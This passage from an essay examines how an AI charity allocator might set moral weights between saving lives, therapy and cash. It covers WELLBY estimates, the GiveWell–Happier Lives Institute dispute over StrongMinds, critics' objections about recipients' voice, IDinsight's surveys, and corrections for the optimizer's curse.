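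The only estimate of the neutral point from a low-income setting is 0.56, from a survey of just 70 people in Ghana and Kenya. The Kenyans rated their lives at 2.3 on average, perhaps partly because the question came at the end of the survey. A neutral point of 2.5 would imply that the average Kenyan respondent was better off dead. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to apply estimates from richer countries to rural Kenya.

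The institute also used trials of cash transfers in Kenya to estimate the value of income in WELLBYs. It modelled an initial rise in life satisfaction that faded by 32% a year, and added effects on the rest of the household. It estimated that doubling a household's consumption for a year produces about 7 WELLBYs (range 2 to 19), or roughly 1.5 per person. At 1.5 WELLBYs per person, programme A has to produce more than 75 WELLBYs per death averted to beat programme B. For the four-year-old in the example, it does so if the neutral point is below about 2.8. Only two of the estimates in Dupret's list, 5.30 and 6.05, are higher.

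The formula also assumes that a death is bad in proportion to all the wellbeing the person loses, a view philosophers call deprivationism. On this view, the death of a two-year-old is worse than that of a twenty-year-old. The time-relative interest account reverses that order because it discounts the loss more when the person has a weaker psychological connection to their future self, and a toddler has few plans or memories to connect them.

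The institute modelled this discount as a factor that rises in a straight line from 0 at three months before birth to 1 at some age between 10 and 21. If it reaches 1 at age 15, the four-year-old's factor is 0.28 and the loss falls from 124 WELLBYs to about 35, while the loss from a fifteen-year-old's death would be 102 WELLBYs. Using its full range of inputs, the institute found that averting a young child's death was worth as much as doubling one person's consumption for 154 years on deprivationism and 33 years on the time-relative account. A is therefore about three times as good as B on deprivationism, but B is about one and a half times as good as A on the time-relative account.

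GiveWell's age curve rises from birth to a peak between ages five and nine, then falls as people have fewer years left. The rise fits the idea that a newborn has less of a stake in the future, but the curve as a whole matches neither account. An allocator that switched to the time-relative account would also move money within health, from programmes that save infants to those that save adolescents and young adults.

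Other philosophical views lower the value of saving lives further. Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, so the only harm left to count is the family's grief. The institute estimated this harm at about 6 WELLBYs, or four person-years of doubled consumption, though its evidence came mostly from rich countries. People who think it is good to create happy lives must also consider that parents may have fewer children when more survive. In some places, that could offset much of the value they see in saving a life.

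### The dispute over therapy

StrongMinds is a charity that treats depression through group therapy led by trained lay people, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. The Happier Lives Institute argued that StrongMinds did about as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets. In March 2023 GiveWell reviewed the analysis, accepted WELLBYs for the sake of the comparison, and concluded that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the nets, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%.

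| Input | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GiveWell's extra discounts for biased answers, unpublished studies and weaker results at scale | none | × 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
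| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 for nets | 81 | 70 |

Most of the disagreement was about evidence rather than ethics. The institute assumed that each other member of the household gained 53% as much as the person in therapy, while GiveWell guessed 15%. The institute's figure came from three small studies of families in unusual circumstances, such as children with a severe neurological illness. In one of them the parents' depression had actually got worse, and correcting that error alone lowered the figure to 38%.

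GiveWell also objected that the institute's figures implied that treating about 20 people with therapy was worth as much as preventing one child's death, which it found unintuitive. That intuition is a reasonable warning sign, but using it to lower an estimate of therapy's effect mixes a moral judgement into an empirical one.

The institute's estimate has since moved much closer to GiveWell's. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) estimates 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, up from 30 in the 2023 version but about half the original 77. A Happier Lives Institute summary puts the benefit to each household member at 16% of the recipient's. The total per person treated is now 1.80 WELLBYs, almost exactly GiveWell's 1.8. The remaining gap between the institute's 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and GiveWell's 17 comes from cost, which the institute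 now puts at $45 per person. At that cost, GiveWell's 2023 effect estimate would also give 40. Treating roughly 140 people would now equal averting one child's death, so GiveWell's objection from intuition is much weaker.

The evidence is still weak. The only randomised trial of a StrongMinds programme found very small effects. Relying on it alone would give 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than the institute's 7.55 for cash transfers. McGuire and colleagues give the trial 20% of the weight because it tested a pilot for adolescents, led by inexperienced young facilitators, in which 44% of participants attended no sessions. The pilot was also the first time StrongMinds had worked through a partner organisation, but that is now a weaker reason to discount the trial because StrongMinds delivers all its therapy through partners.

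This change also affects the cost. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) reports that StrongMinds spent $23 per person in 2024 and was aiming for $20, which would raise the estimate to 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 if the therapy worked as well as before. StrongMinds is raising money for a new trial that could test whether it does.

The neutral point doesn't affect the comparison with cash, since neither programme's main benefit is preventing deaths, but it does affect the comparison with nets. On the institute's original inputs for nets, StrongMinds at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 is more cost-effective than nets only if the neutral point is above about 2.9. If StrongMinds costs $23 per person and its effect is unchanged, that threshold falls to about 0.65, which is just above the estimate from Ghana and Kenya and below the Treasury's.

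The figure for nets is also in doubt. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), by Giving What We Can, describes a test that applied assumptions from the institute's later work on malnutrition to its older model of nets. This raised the estimated improvement in people's lives so much that nets came out roughly level with the institute's top charities. Giving What We Can called the result highly uncertain and decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet. The institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and plans to revisit them, but said there is still little direct evidence of how malaria control affects wellbeing.

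### When defensible weights reverse the ranking

If reasonable sets of weights favour different options, an AI allocator can use one set throughout, average several, or tell its user that the answer depends on the weights.

A system that manages one budget should use the same weights throughout, because inconsistent weights can lead it to avert fewer deaths for the same gain in consumption. Suppose one part of the system values averting a death at 134 years of doubled consumption and another part values it at 50, and both can buy a year of doubled consumption for $100. The first will pay $10,000 to avert a death, while the second will turn down a chance to avert one for $5,500. If each moved $55,000 to the option it had rejected, the first would avert 5.5 fewer deaths and the second 10 more, a net gain of 4.5 with no change in total consumption. But a chatbot that advises thousands of donors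 is not managing one budget, and a fixed set of weights would apply its developer's values to all of them. GiveWell does not regard its own weights as the only reasonable standard.

The result of averaging people's valuations depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. In 2018, GiveWell's staff valued preventing a child's death at anywhere from 8 to 100 years of doubled consumption. The average of those two extremes is 54, which narrowly favours A. But the same two views can be expressed as valuing a year of doubled consumption 1/8 or 1/100 as much as preventing a child's death. Those fractions average 0.0675, which makes preventing a death worth about 15 doubled years and favours B by more than three to one. An allocator that averages therefore has to justify its choice of unit, which reopens most of the moral disagreement that averaging was meant to settle.

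For a system that only advises, reporting the reversal is usually best. It can state the break-even in one sentence, such as "A is better if preventing this death matters more than doubling 50 people's consumption for a year." GiveWell already publishes a tool that lets donors enter their own weights. In its first recommendations, the Happier Lives Institute chose StrongMinds but noted that the Against Malaria Foundation could be better under some assumptions, and a year later it named both as top charities. The system still has to decide which views to mention, because the Epicurean view that death does not harm the person who dies could reverse many rankings of health programmes. A sensible test is whether the break-even falls within a range that the user, or the charity that runs the system, has agreed to treat as reasonable.

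If a system has authority to spend, its owner needs to set the weights and the range beforehand. When the break-even falls inside the range, the system could refer the decision to a person or divide the money in proportions the owner has chosen. GiveWell considered something similar in 2020, a separate pot for grants that satisfy "other reasonable moral weights". The system can report the loss from dividing the money under different weights. For someone who values a death averted at 134, each dollar moved from A to B achieves 63% less, and for someone who values it at 33, each dollar left in A achieves 34% less than it would in B.

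## Asking recipients what they value, or giving them cash

Owners who set an allocator's moral weights usually do so for places where they will never live, and the families there have no say in the weights. The alienation objection is that treating those families only as units of benefit wrongs them, even when the allocator's estimates are right.

### Wrong values, no voice and no accountability

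In a reply to the philosopher Peter Singer, quoted in *On effective altruism* (Opalo, 2015), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein objects that effective altruists are committed to one another rather than to the people they want to help. People in extreme poverty rarely have the time or money to join the movement, so its members can discuss them for years without talking to them. Rubenstein does not object to measuring effects, and calls the movement's attention to evidence far superior to appeals built on dramatic pictures and celebrities.

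The philosopher Alice Crary (2021) goes further in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. Effective altruists reason from what Crary calls a god's eye view, as if anyone could see what matters by standing back far enough. Crary thinks some values are visible only to people with the right sensitivity, and that a just understanding of an unjust situation has to draw on the suffering of those at the bottom of it. On this view, insisting on a neutral calculation looks like "a refusal to listen to demands for justice", and recruiting a more diverse staff doesn't help, because the new staff still have to express their views in a form that fits the calculation. In an *Open to Debate* debate, Crary (2024) added that the movement spends vast sums and shapes policy "with little accountability".

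The philosopher Leif Wenar (2006) explains in *Accountability in International Development Aid* that an agency is accountable only if somebody has the power to set the standard it must meet, judge whether it has met it, and penalise it if it hasn't. Poor people's power to penalise rich people for bad aid, he writes, is "virtually zero". That matters more if aid can do harm, and Wenar (2010) argues in *Poverty is No Pond* that even aid that helps overall probably leaves some people worse off. It may, for example, strengthen an official who preys on them or train them for jobs that don't exist. Wenar suggests that readers imagine much wealthier foreigners running such projects in their own community.

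These critics make three complaints, which need different remedies. Suppose an allocator sends bednets to a village whose residents would rather have a borehole, because fetching water takes up half the day. The allocator has the wrong values, and better information could correct them. If it instead guesses right and pays for the borehole, the residents still have no voice in the decision. When the pump breaks a year later, they are the first to know, but they can't make anybody repair it or stop the contractor from getting the next grant, so there is no accountability either.

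Critics often add that allocators answer only to donors. In 2006 Wenar found that even donors had little power over aid agencies, because it was too hard for them to find out which projects worked. GiveWell has since made this easier, and programmes it rates poorly can lose their funding, as the water dispensers in Kenya did. This has made charities more accountable to donors, but not much more accountable to recipients. Few recipients could contest a cost-effectiveness calculation as Wenar did. He argued that GiveWell's early estimate of $820 per life saved by bednets ignored what other funders would have done, and he could do so because GiveWell had published its reasoning and he had the training to criticise it.

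Accountability also has drawbacks, as Wenar stresses. It takes money away from programmes, and publicity about work that empowers poor people can help local bosses find and threaten those doing it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended effective altruism on the broader ground that its critics offer no workable alternative. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) offers the example of South Korea in reply, which went from very poor to very wealthy within a generation. South Korea's growth is a real alternative for reducing poverty, but a dictator ran the country at the time, so it hardly shows how to give poor people a say.

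### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

The obvious way to correct wrong values is to ask recipients what they value. In 2018–19 IDinsight, a research organisation working for GiveWell, surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes some questions that measured the value of a statistical life, and others that asked respondents to take the community's point of view and choose between a programme that saves more lives and one that gives more people cash. Raising the number of cash recipients until a respondent switches to the cash programme shows roughly how many transfers they think a life is worth.

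Respondents valued averting a death more highly than researchers had extrapolated from earlier studies, and they consistently prioritized children under five over older people. GiveWell doubled the value it placed on a young child's life relative to income. It also stopped using its staff's median view that a young child's life was worth only half an older person's. According to IDinsight, these changes moved money towards health charities, especially those that save young children.

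IDinsight thinks this may put GiveWell among the most democratic private foundations in the world. IDinsight has an interest in saying so because it did the work, but few foundations seem to have done anything like it. By Wenar's test, it is still a small transfer of power. The respondents influenced a standard, but GiveWell decided how much their answers should count, and the respondents gained no way to judge or penalise anyone.

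In its 2020 document on moral weights, GiveWell wrote that "we don't really trust the results" as a coherent picture of what people want. The questions were numerically difficult, and people may have given the answers they thought an interviewer would approve of. Respondents appeared to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, which nobody could explain except as an accident of small samples. Many put the value of a life above $10 million. GiveWell accepted that this might be a true preference but said it was "not helpful for resource allocation". It also worried that the answers might rest on opinions it fundamentally disagreed with.

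These are different sorts of doubt. Any competent researcher would discount the odd result for seven-year-olds. But if GiveWell sets aside a possibly sincere answer because it is inconvenient, or because GiveWell might disagree with the reasons for it, then recipients' views count only when they are close enough to GiveWell's own. An allocator could act on a value of $10 million per life without much trouble. GiveWell may be right not to do that, but GiveWell made the decision, and that is what people object to when they complain of having no voice.

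### The 2025 pilots

In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to find out whether better techniques would produce more trustworthy answers. In March, IDinsight began with qualitative interviews in Homa Bay, in western Kenya. In May and June, it ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, in northern India.

Some of the techniques tested understanding by asking respondents to explain the question back to the interviewer and say how certain they were of their answers. Others were meant to reduce the gap between what people say about an imaginary choice and what they would do in a real one. Interviewers read out a warning about that gap or gave people time to think. In one design, respondents estimated what other people would choose and could earn a reward, on the theory that people are franker about their neighbours than about themselves. The team also tried the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring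 rule that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019, and about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. When interviewers asked why, many people said they had a duty to save the life, whatever the alternative.

The same thing happened with less extreme outcomes. Many respondents would not name any number of cash transfers that outweighed reducing anaemia in children. Nearly everyone refused to trade away a young woman's access to family planning, perhaps partly because the alternative was no access to contraception at all. Asking people what they would pay for family planning, after helping them picture the situation, worked better, although those who knew the market price tended to anchor on it.

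IDinsight concluded that its 2019 method of asking people directly for a valuation was still the best available for comparing lives with income. Similar results six years apart gave it some confidence in the method. The agreement makes it less likely that the answers reflect simple confusion, but it doesn't rule out a steady bias, since people may have wanted to sound decent in front of an interviewer in both years. GiveWell plans to collect more survey data and to study the choices people make in real life. Studying those choices avoids the interviewer's influence, but income still affects what people will pay.

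### Treating a refusal as a number

An allocator that wants a single weight for saving a life relative to giving cash must decide how to count people who refuse to make the trade at any number. That decision can determine which programme it funds, even though it looks like data cleaning. Suppose 100 people are asked how many recipients a cash programme would need before they would choose it over saving one life. Thirty say 50, 15 say 100, 30 say 1,000, and 25 say they would never choose cash. If the allocator counts a refusal as an infinite value, the average is infinite, but the median is 1,000. If it excludes refusals as invalid, the median falls to 100. Where saving a child costs as much as 300 transfers, the allocator would fund the life-saving programme if it used the median of 1,000 and the cash programme if it used the median of 100.

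At present prices the choice is rarely that close. GiveWell estimated that averting a child's death with nets in Ituri costs $3,800, and a GiveDirectly transfer costs about $1,200 per household. The choice there is between saving one child's life and giving cash to about three households, and all 100 of these imaginary respondents would choose to save the child.

Refusals cause more trouble when the allocator has to compare health programmes with each other. Someone who won't accept any amount of cash in place of saving a child's life or preventing a child's anaemia hasn't said how many cases of anaemia matter as much as a life. If the allocator records both values as infinite, it can't rank a programme that saves lives against one that prevents anaemia.

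People who refuse are also probably stating a rule about how a funder may behave, rather than reporting an enormous value. Someone may ride a motorcycle taxi to a better-paid job every day, accepting a small risk of death for more income, yet believe that a funder that could save a child must not hand out money instead. Converting that belief into a price, even an infinite one, misreports what the person said.

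The allocator can't simply adopt the rule, because about three-quarters of the Kenyan respondents would trade at some number and their views count too. The most honest course is to report the refusals separately, calculate the median with and without them, and send the decision to a person when the two medians favour different programmes. IDinsight recommends going beyond individual interviews and having groups discuss such choices. This seems a better way to learn whether people would still refuse after hearing from a neighbour who needs the cash.

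Crary would probably still object, because the respondents had to say how many cash transfers are worth as much as saving a child's life, and nobody asked them why there was money for only one of the two or who was responsible for that. An interviewer could easily ask these questions, but an allocator that only chooses between grants could do little with the answers. Crary's position also leaves open which community should get the money when two make just demands on it, since being sensitive to both doesn't decide between them.

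### Letting recipients choose with cash

An allocator that gives cash doesn't need to survey recipients about how much they value different benefits. A household that receives $1,000 can decide for itself whether to mend the roof, pay school fees or see a doctor. GiveDirectly gives this as its reason for prioritising recipients' own preferences, and argues that estimates based mainly on consumption and health may miss other benefits, such as better mental health and education.

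This seems to conflict with what people told IDinsight. When asked what a funder should do for a community, many preferred saving lives to giving out even large amounts of cash. So a funder that gives cash instead of nets out of respect for recipients' preferences may be going against what similar people have said they prefer. How people spend a transfer shows what they do with their own money, while the survey shows what they think someone else should do with money meant for everybody, and neither is obviously their real preference.

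In 2024, GiveWell re-examined the evidence on GiveDirectly's main programme for the first time since 2019 and raised its rating of cash to three to four times its benchmark. Almost half of the increase came from one trial, Egger and colleagues (2022), which studied transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages in western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which villages received the programme and varied the share of villages receiving it from area to area, so they could measure effects on neighbours as well as recipients. Each $1,000 generated about $2,500 of local economic activity, while prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

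GiveWell had previously assumed that transfers left non-recipients slightly worse off. It now attributes about 70% of the $2,500, or $1,750, to them. GiveWell counts only 60% of that, or $1,050, because the multiplier is surprisingly large, has wide margins of error and depends on trade the researchers couldn't fully observe. For Kenya it takes off another fifth, leaving $840, because it thinks neighbours gain less when nearly everyone in a village gets money. For Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda the figure is $735 to $788. Egger and colleagues instead expect larger multipliers in remote places, and a trial in Malawi may help to settle the question. GiveWell calls its discounts highly subjective, so someone else could reasonably give cash a noticeably different rating.

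How long the gains last matters almost as much. About two years after the transfers, recipient families in the Kenyan trial were consuming 13% more than the control group, and preliminary results put the gap at 12% after five to seven years. In its model, GiveWell assumes a gap roughly a third that size by year seven, and it gave the new figure little weight because nobody outside the team had reviewed it. GiveDirectly estimates that accepting the figure in full would add another one to two multiples. That would put cash at four to six times the benchmark, and the top of that range just reaches GiveWell's 2026 funding bar. GiveDirectly has a stake in the result, but it quotes GiveWell's reservations at length.

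### Cash and child deaths

GiveDirectly cites a pooled analysis of cash programmes that found 14% lower mortality among children under five and 30% lower mortality among women. For GiveDirectly's own programme, GiveWell steeply discounted the published results and assumed a 23% fall in deaths among children under five. It applied the discount because the results were much larger than those of government programmes and it couldn't see how cash would produce such a large effect.

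*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025) reports the fuller results from the Kenyan trial, based on a census covering more than 100,000 births. Deaths before age one fell by 48%, and before age five by 45%. The declines were largest in families who received the money around the time of a birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor. This pattern suggests that the cash reduced deaths by helping families get care when a baby was most at risk, and it answers part of GiveWell's doubt.

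Even so, cash is an expensive way to save lives. Suppose 4% of babies would die in their first year without the programme, and a third of the households that receive transfers have a baby at the right time. Giving 1,000 households $1,200 each costs $1.2 million and reaches about 333 babies. A 48% reduction in deaths would save about six of them, at nearly $190,000 each. If every household were expecting a baby, the cost per life saved would fall to about $62,500, which is still some 16 times the cost with nets in Ituri. But the households also get the money, which is most of the value of cash. GiveDirectly is exploring transfers aimed at families at high risk of losing a child.

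### What cash leaves undecided

The pattern around clinics also shows a limit of giving cash. A family can pay to travel to a doctor, but $1,000 won't bring a doctor to a district that has none. Shared goods are hard to buy even when they are worth more than they cost. Suppose a well costs $20,000 and is worth $400 to each of 100 households. If each paid $200, every household would gain. But each would gain more by letting the others pay and still drawing water, so the village may never build the well unless somebody can organise the payments. Mosquito control and vaccination have the same problem, since part of the benefit goes to neighbours.

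Somebody also has to choose who gets the money. GiveDirectly gives to every household in the poor villages it selects, which avoids singling out families but still requires choosing between villages. When GiveWell published its re-estimate, GiveDirectly had reached less than 4% of the people in extreme poverty in the countries where it worked. The rest had no more say than they would have had over nets. Where software ranks households for transfers, as in Togo, a family can miss out because of a calculation it has never seen. Cash therefore lets recipients decide how to spend the money, but people have no say in whether they receive it and still can't penalise a charity that passes them over.

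Health programmes may also do much more good per dollar. Nets in Ituri are rated at 16 times the benchmark and cash at about 3.5, so preferring cash means assuming that the model misses more than three-quarters of cash's value. Dignity and freedom of choice are worth something, and GiveWell's units leave autonomy out. But $1 million would avert about 263 child deaths if spent on nets in Ituri, or give cash to about 833 households. A person can coherently value choice that much, though most of the people IDinsight surveyed seem not to.

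### AI interviews and simulated respondents

A language model that can hold a spoken conversation could consult far more than 1,820 people, in Dholuo or Kikamba as well as English. It could ask open questions, such as what a village lacks most, follow up on the reasons, and later explain what the funder decided and why. Larger samples would resolve oddities like the seven-year-olds, but they wouldn't remove a bias that affects everyone, and a poor family may be as careful about what it tells a donor's machine as what it tells a donor's interviewer. The sample would also miss people who have no phone or whose language the model handles badly, and they are likely to be among the poorest.

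More interviews would mainly help with the complaint about wrong values. To give people a voice, the allocator's owner has to let their answers change decisions, for example by allowing a village to turn down one programme and take another of similar cost. Accountability requires further powers, and the owner could, for example, hold back a contractor's next payment until a named person has dealt with the complaint about the broken pump. A village chief could capture such powers by speaking for the village without consulting its residents, and Wenar observes that without good institutions, resources flow to whoever already has power.

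A cheaper option is to have a model answer in place of recipients, for example as a 35-year-old farmer in Homa Bay. This could help find confusing questions before a real survey, but it is much weaker as a source of moral weights, because the answers can only be checked against those of real farmers, which nobody has for most places. Before 2019, researchers had extrapolated poor people's values from other studies, and when IDinsight asked people directly, they valued life more highly than the extrapolations had suggested. A model trained on published research could easily repeat that mistake, or reproduce GiveWell's own weights as if they were the farmer's.

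Recipients would still lose their say even if a model predicted their answers accurately, just as voters would if a government cancelled an election because it could forecast the result. The farmer in Homa Bay doesn't know that a model has answered for them, so they can't reject the question, change their mind after hearing a neighbour, or complain when the funder ignores the answer. An allocator that uses simulated answers should label them as its own estimates and never count them as consultation.

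## Correcting estimates for having picked the highest

Whoever sets the moral weights, an allocator ranks programmes by estimates that contain errors, and the top programme is there partly because of errors in its estimate. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives a simple example in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Programme A would save 350 lives and B would save 400, but an evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10. A then looks better, at 450 lives to B's 410, so the evaluator funds A and saves 350 lives instead of the expected 450.

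### Why the winner disappoints

An estimate is unbiased if it is too high as much as it is too low, so that its errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even unbiased estimates become biased once somebody picks the highest. The proof is short. Call the programme with the highest estimate *w*, for winner, and the programme that is truly best *b*. Write *V* for an estimate, *μ* for a true value and E for an average over all the ways the errors could turn out. Then:

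E[*V*(*w*)] ≥ E[*V*(*b*)] = *μ*(*b*) ≥ E[*μ*(*w*)]

Let *b* be the option with the highest true value. The allocator picks the option with the highest estimate, so the winner's estimate is at least as high as *b*'s. Because the estimates are unbiased, *b*'s estimate equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The two are equal on average only if *b* wins every time.

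Suppose three programmes are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the allocator picks the best programme 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper that named the optimizer's curse. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

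Picking the option with the highest estimate may be fine, but as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, the naive estimate of what that choice will achieve is too optimistic. Making many choices doesn't cancel the error. If an allocator picks the better-looking of two equally good programmes in each of 50 districts, it overestimates its result by about 0.56 standard deviations per district on average.

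The overestimate also grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is expected to be too high by about 1.5 standard errors among 10 options, 2.0 among 30 and 3.9 among 10,000. For example, if every programme is really worth 5x on GiveWell's scale and each estimate has a standard error of 4x, the best-looking of 10 programmes will appear to be worth about 11x, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 20x. A team of human analysts might model ten programmes in a season, while an AI allocator could score 10,000 in a night and report a much higher top estimate for a programme that was no better than the rest.

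### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the allocator would have expected of such a programme before seeing the evidence on it. The noisier the estimate, the harder the pull:

corrected estimate = prior mean + *k* × (estimate − prior mean)

*k* = 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

The noise variance is the square of the estimate's standard error, and the prior variance is the variance of true values among programmes of that kind. The formula is exact if both the true values and the errors are normally distributed.

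In titotal's model, programmes save 0 lives per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose one programme has an estimate of 150, with noise that has a standard deviation of 50. The noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance, so *k* is 0.8, and multiplying the estimate by *k* corrects it to 120. A more speculative programme has an estimate of 400, with a noise standard deviation of 200. Its noise variance is four times the prior variance, so *k* is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 80, which puts it below the first programme. It would have needed an original estimate of 600 to tie.

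If the assumptions about the prior and the noise are right, this correction removes the bias, however many programmes are compared. The corrected figure is the average true value of all the programmes that would have received that estimate, so it already accounts for those whose estimates were too high by chance.

To test how much the correction helps, titotal ran 10,000 simulations with 15 well-evidenced programmes and 15 speculative ones, giving both groups the same spread of true values. The highest raw estimate belonged to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinkage, the allocator chose a well-evidenced programme 90% of the time, and its choice between the top programme from each group was right about 75% of the time.

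If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, because it moves each one the same fraction of the way towards the prior mean. It can still change which programmes get funded. With a prior mean of 3x, a prior spread of 3x and noise of 3x, *k* is 0.5, and programmes estimated at 10x and 8x become 6.5x and 5.5x. Their order is the same, but the second now misses a funding bar of 6x.

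The reversal in titotal's example also depends on speculative programmes varying no more in true value than the others do. If the spread of their true values were 400 instead of 100, *k* would be 0.8, the estimate of 400 would shrink only to 320, and the speculative programme would stay well ahead. People who favour long shots, such as campaigns for political reform, often believe that the true values of such programmes do vary more widely. They may be right, but the noisy estimates alone can't establish it, because noise also spreads out the estimates.

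Scoring more programmes still has some value when they really differ, but scoring fewer of them carefully can work slightly better. In the same model, an allocator that scores 30 programmes with noise of 50 picks a winner that saves about 183 lives on average. One that scores 10,000 with noise of 200 picks a winner that saves about 172 on average, although its estimated total is about 860. An allocator could combine the two approaches by scoring thousands of programmes roughly and then studying the top few using fresh evidence, since rereading the same evidence would mostly repeat the same errors.

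Companies that test changes to their websites have a version of this problem, because they often use one experiment both to choose a change and to report how well it worked. Mudd and colleagues (2025) note that the resulting bias is larger when the estimates are noisier and when the threshold for selection is higher. So a funder that raises its threshold should put slightly less trust in the estimates for the programmes that still pass.

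### Where the prior comes from

GiveWell was arguing about this long before it considered a formula. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked readers to compare a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone trusts the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, applied this intuition by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three 5-star reviews yield a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 yield 4.70.

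Karnofsky criticized people who multiply rough guesses together, subtract something to be cautious, and treat the result as settled. His example was Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who had defended a deworming charity in 2010 by supposing that 26% of its money was wasted. That raised the cost of preventing a DALY only from $3.40 to $4.60, which still looked excellent. But the 26% discount didn't account for how unreliable the estimate itself was, and correcting the five spreadsheet mistakes in the $3.40 figure raised it about a hundredfold.

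The same point applies to extravagant claims. Suppose someone says an action will do *X* units of good, with a standard error of *X*, when ordinary actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shrinkage reduces the estimate to *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. Once *X* is above 1, larger claims therefore get smaller estimates. Even a flat discount of 99.99%, by contrast, would let a large enough claim beat everything else.

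Toby Ord replied in the comments that Giving What We Can already weighted its estimates informally in this way, but he objected to using a bell curve as the prior. If a few actions really do enormous good, the prior should have a longer tail, and a big claim shouldn't shrink to almost nothing. The shape of the prior matters a great deal for extravagant claims and much less for comparing one bed net campaign with another.

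Karnofsky didn't think the formula could be used for charities. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows how much good the average deworming charity does, or whether the right comparison is with deworming charities, health charities or all charities. Even BeerAdvocate had no particular reason to use ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. So he preferred to rely on intuition and say openly that he was doing so.

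In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Chris Smith (2019), who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, thought this approach relied too heavily on the mathematics. A proper prior requires records that pair past estimates with measured results, and most charitable programmes have no such records. The formula therefore "solves" a hard problem by assuming a prior that nobody has. Smith argued that if Karnofsky's intuition really were a prior, Karnofsky could draw it as a curve and run the calculation. Smith preferred to check whether a programme looks good under several models, and to favour programmes whose results soon become visible.

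I find Smith persuasive about one-off bets and less so about long lists.

An allocator with thousands of scores can partly estimate the prior from the scores themselves, because their variance is the prior variance plus the noise variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 224, and rescoring the same programmes from independent evidence shows noise with a standard deviation of 200, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 100. This method, called empirical Bayes, doesn't catch errors that all the scores share, and there may be many of these when one AI model does all the scoring.

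### A lower percentile or adjusted inputs

Noah Haber proposed a different remedy in his essay *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, which won a prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work. GiveWell funds programmes whose best-guess estimate meets its cost-effectiveness threshold, however uncertain that guess is. Haber argued that this favours uncertain programmes and less cost-effective ones. He recommended that GiveWell instead simulate the range of possible results for each programme and base decisions on a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile.

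Ranking programmes by their 20th percentile can penalise uncertainty too little or too much. On a bell curve, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. For titotal's two programmes, that lowers the raw estimates of 150 and 400 to 108 and 232, so the speculative one still ranks first. If the estimates have already been shrunk, the rule penalises uncertainty too much. Between corrected estimates of 120 with an uncertainty of 45 and 130 with an uncertainty of 89, it picks the first, which does less good on average.

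A reader of Haber's essay objected that its demonstration assumed a bell curve of true values, with many programmes bunched close together. If a few programmes are far better than the rest, ordinary errors can't hide them. Haber answered that the bell curve was only for illustration. The objection has some merit, but GiveWell's models multiply their inputs together, so the errors multiply too and can produce a few extremely high estimates even when no programme is far better than the rest.

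GiveWell already corrects the inputs to its estimates, so it rejected the percentile rule. The main trial of deworming found that treating children raised their income as adults by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that, a gain of about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes were too small to explain it. It makes almost no adjustment to the results of the trials of seasonal malaria drugs. GiveWell finds it easier to judge the plausibility of a 10% rise in income than that of a programme being worth 20x.

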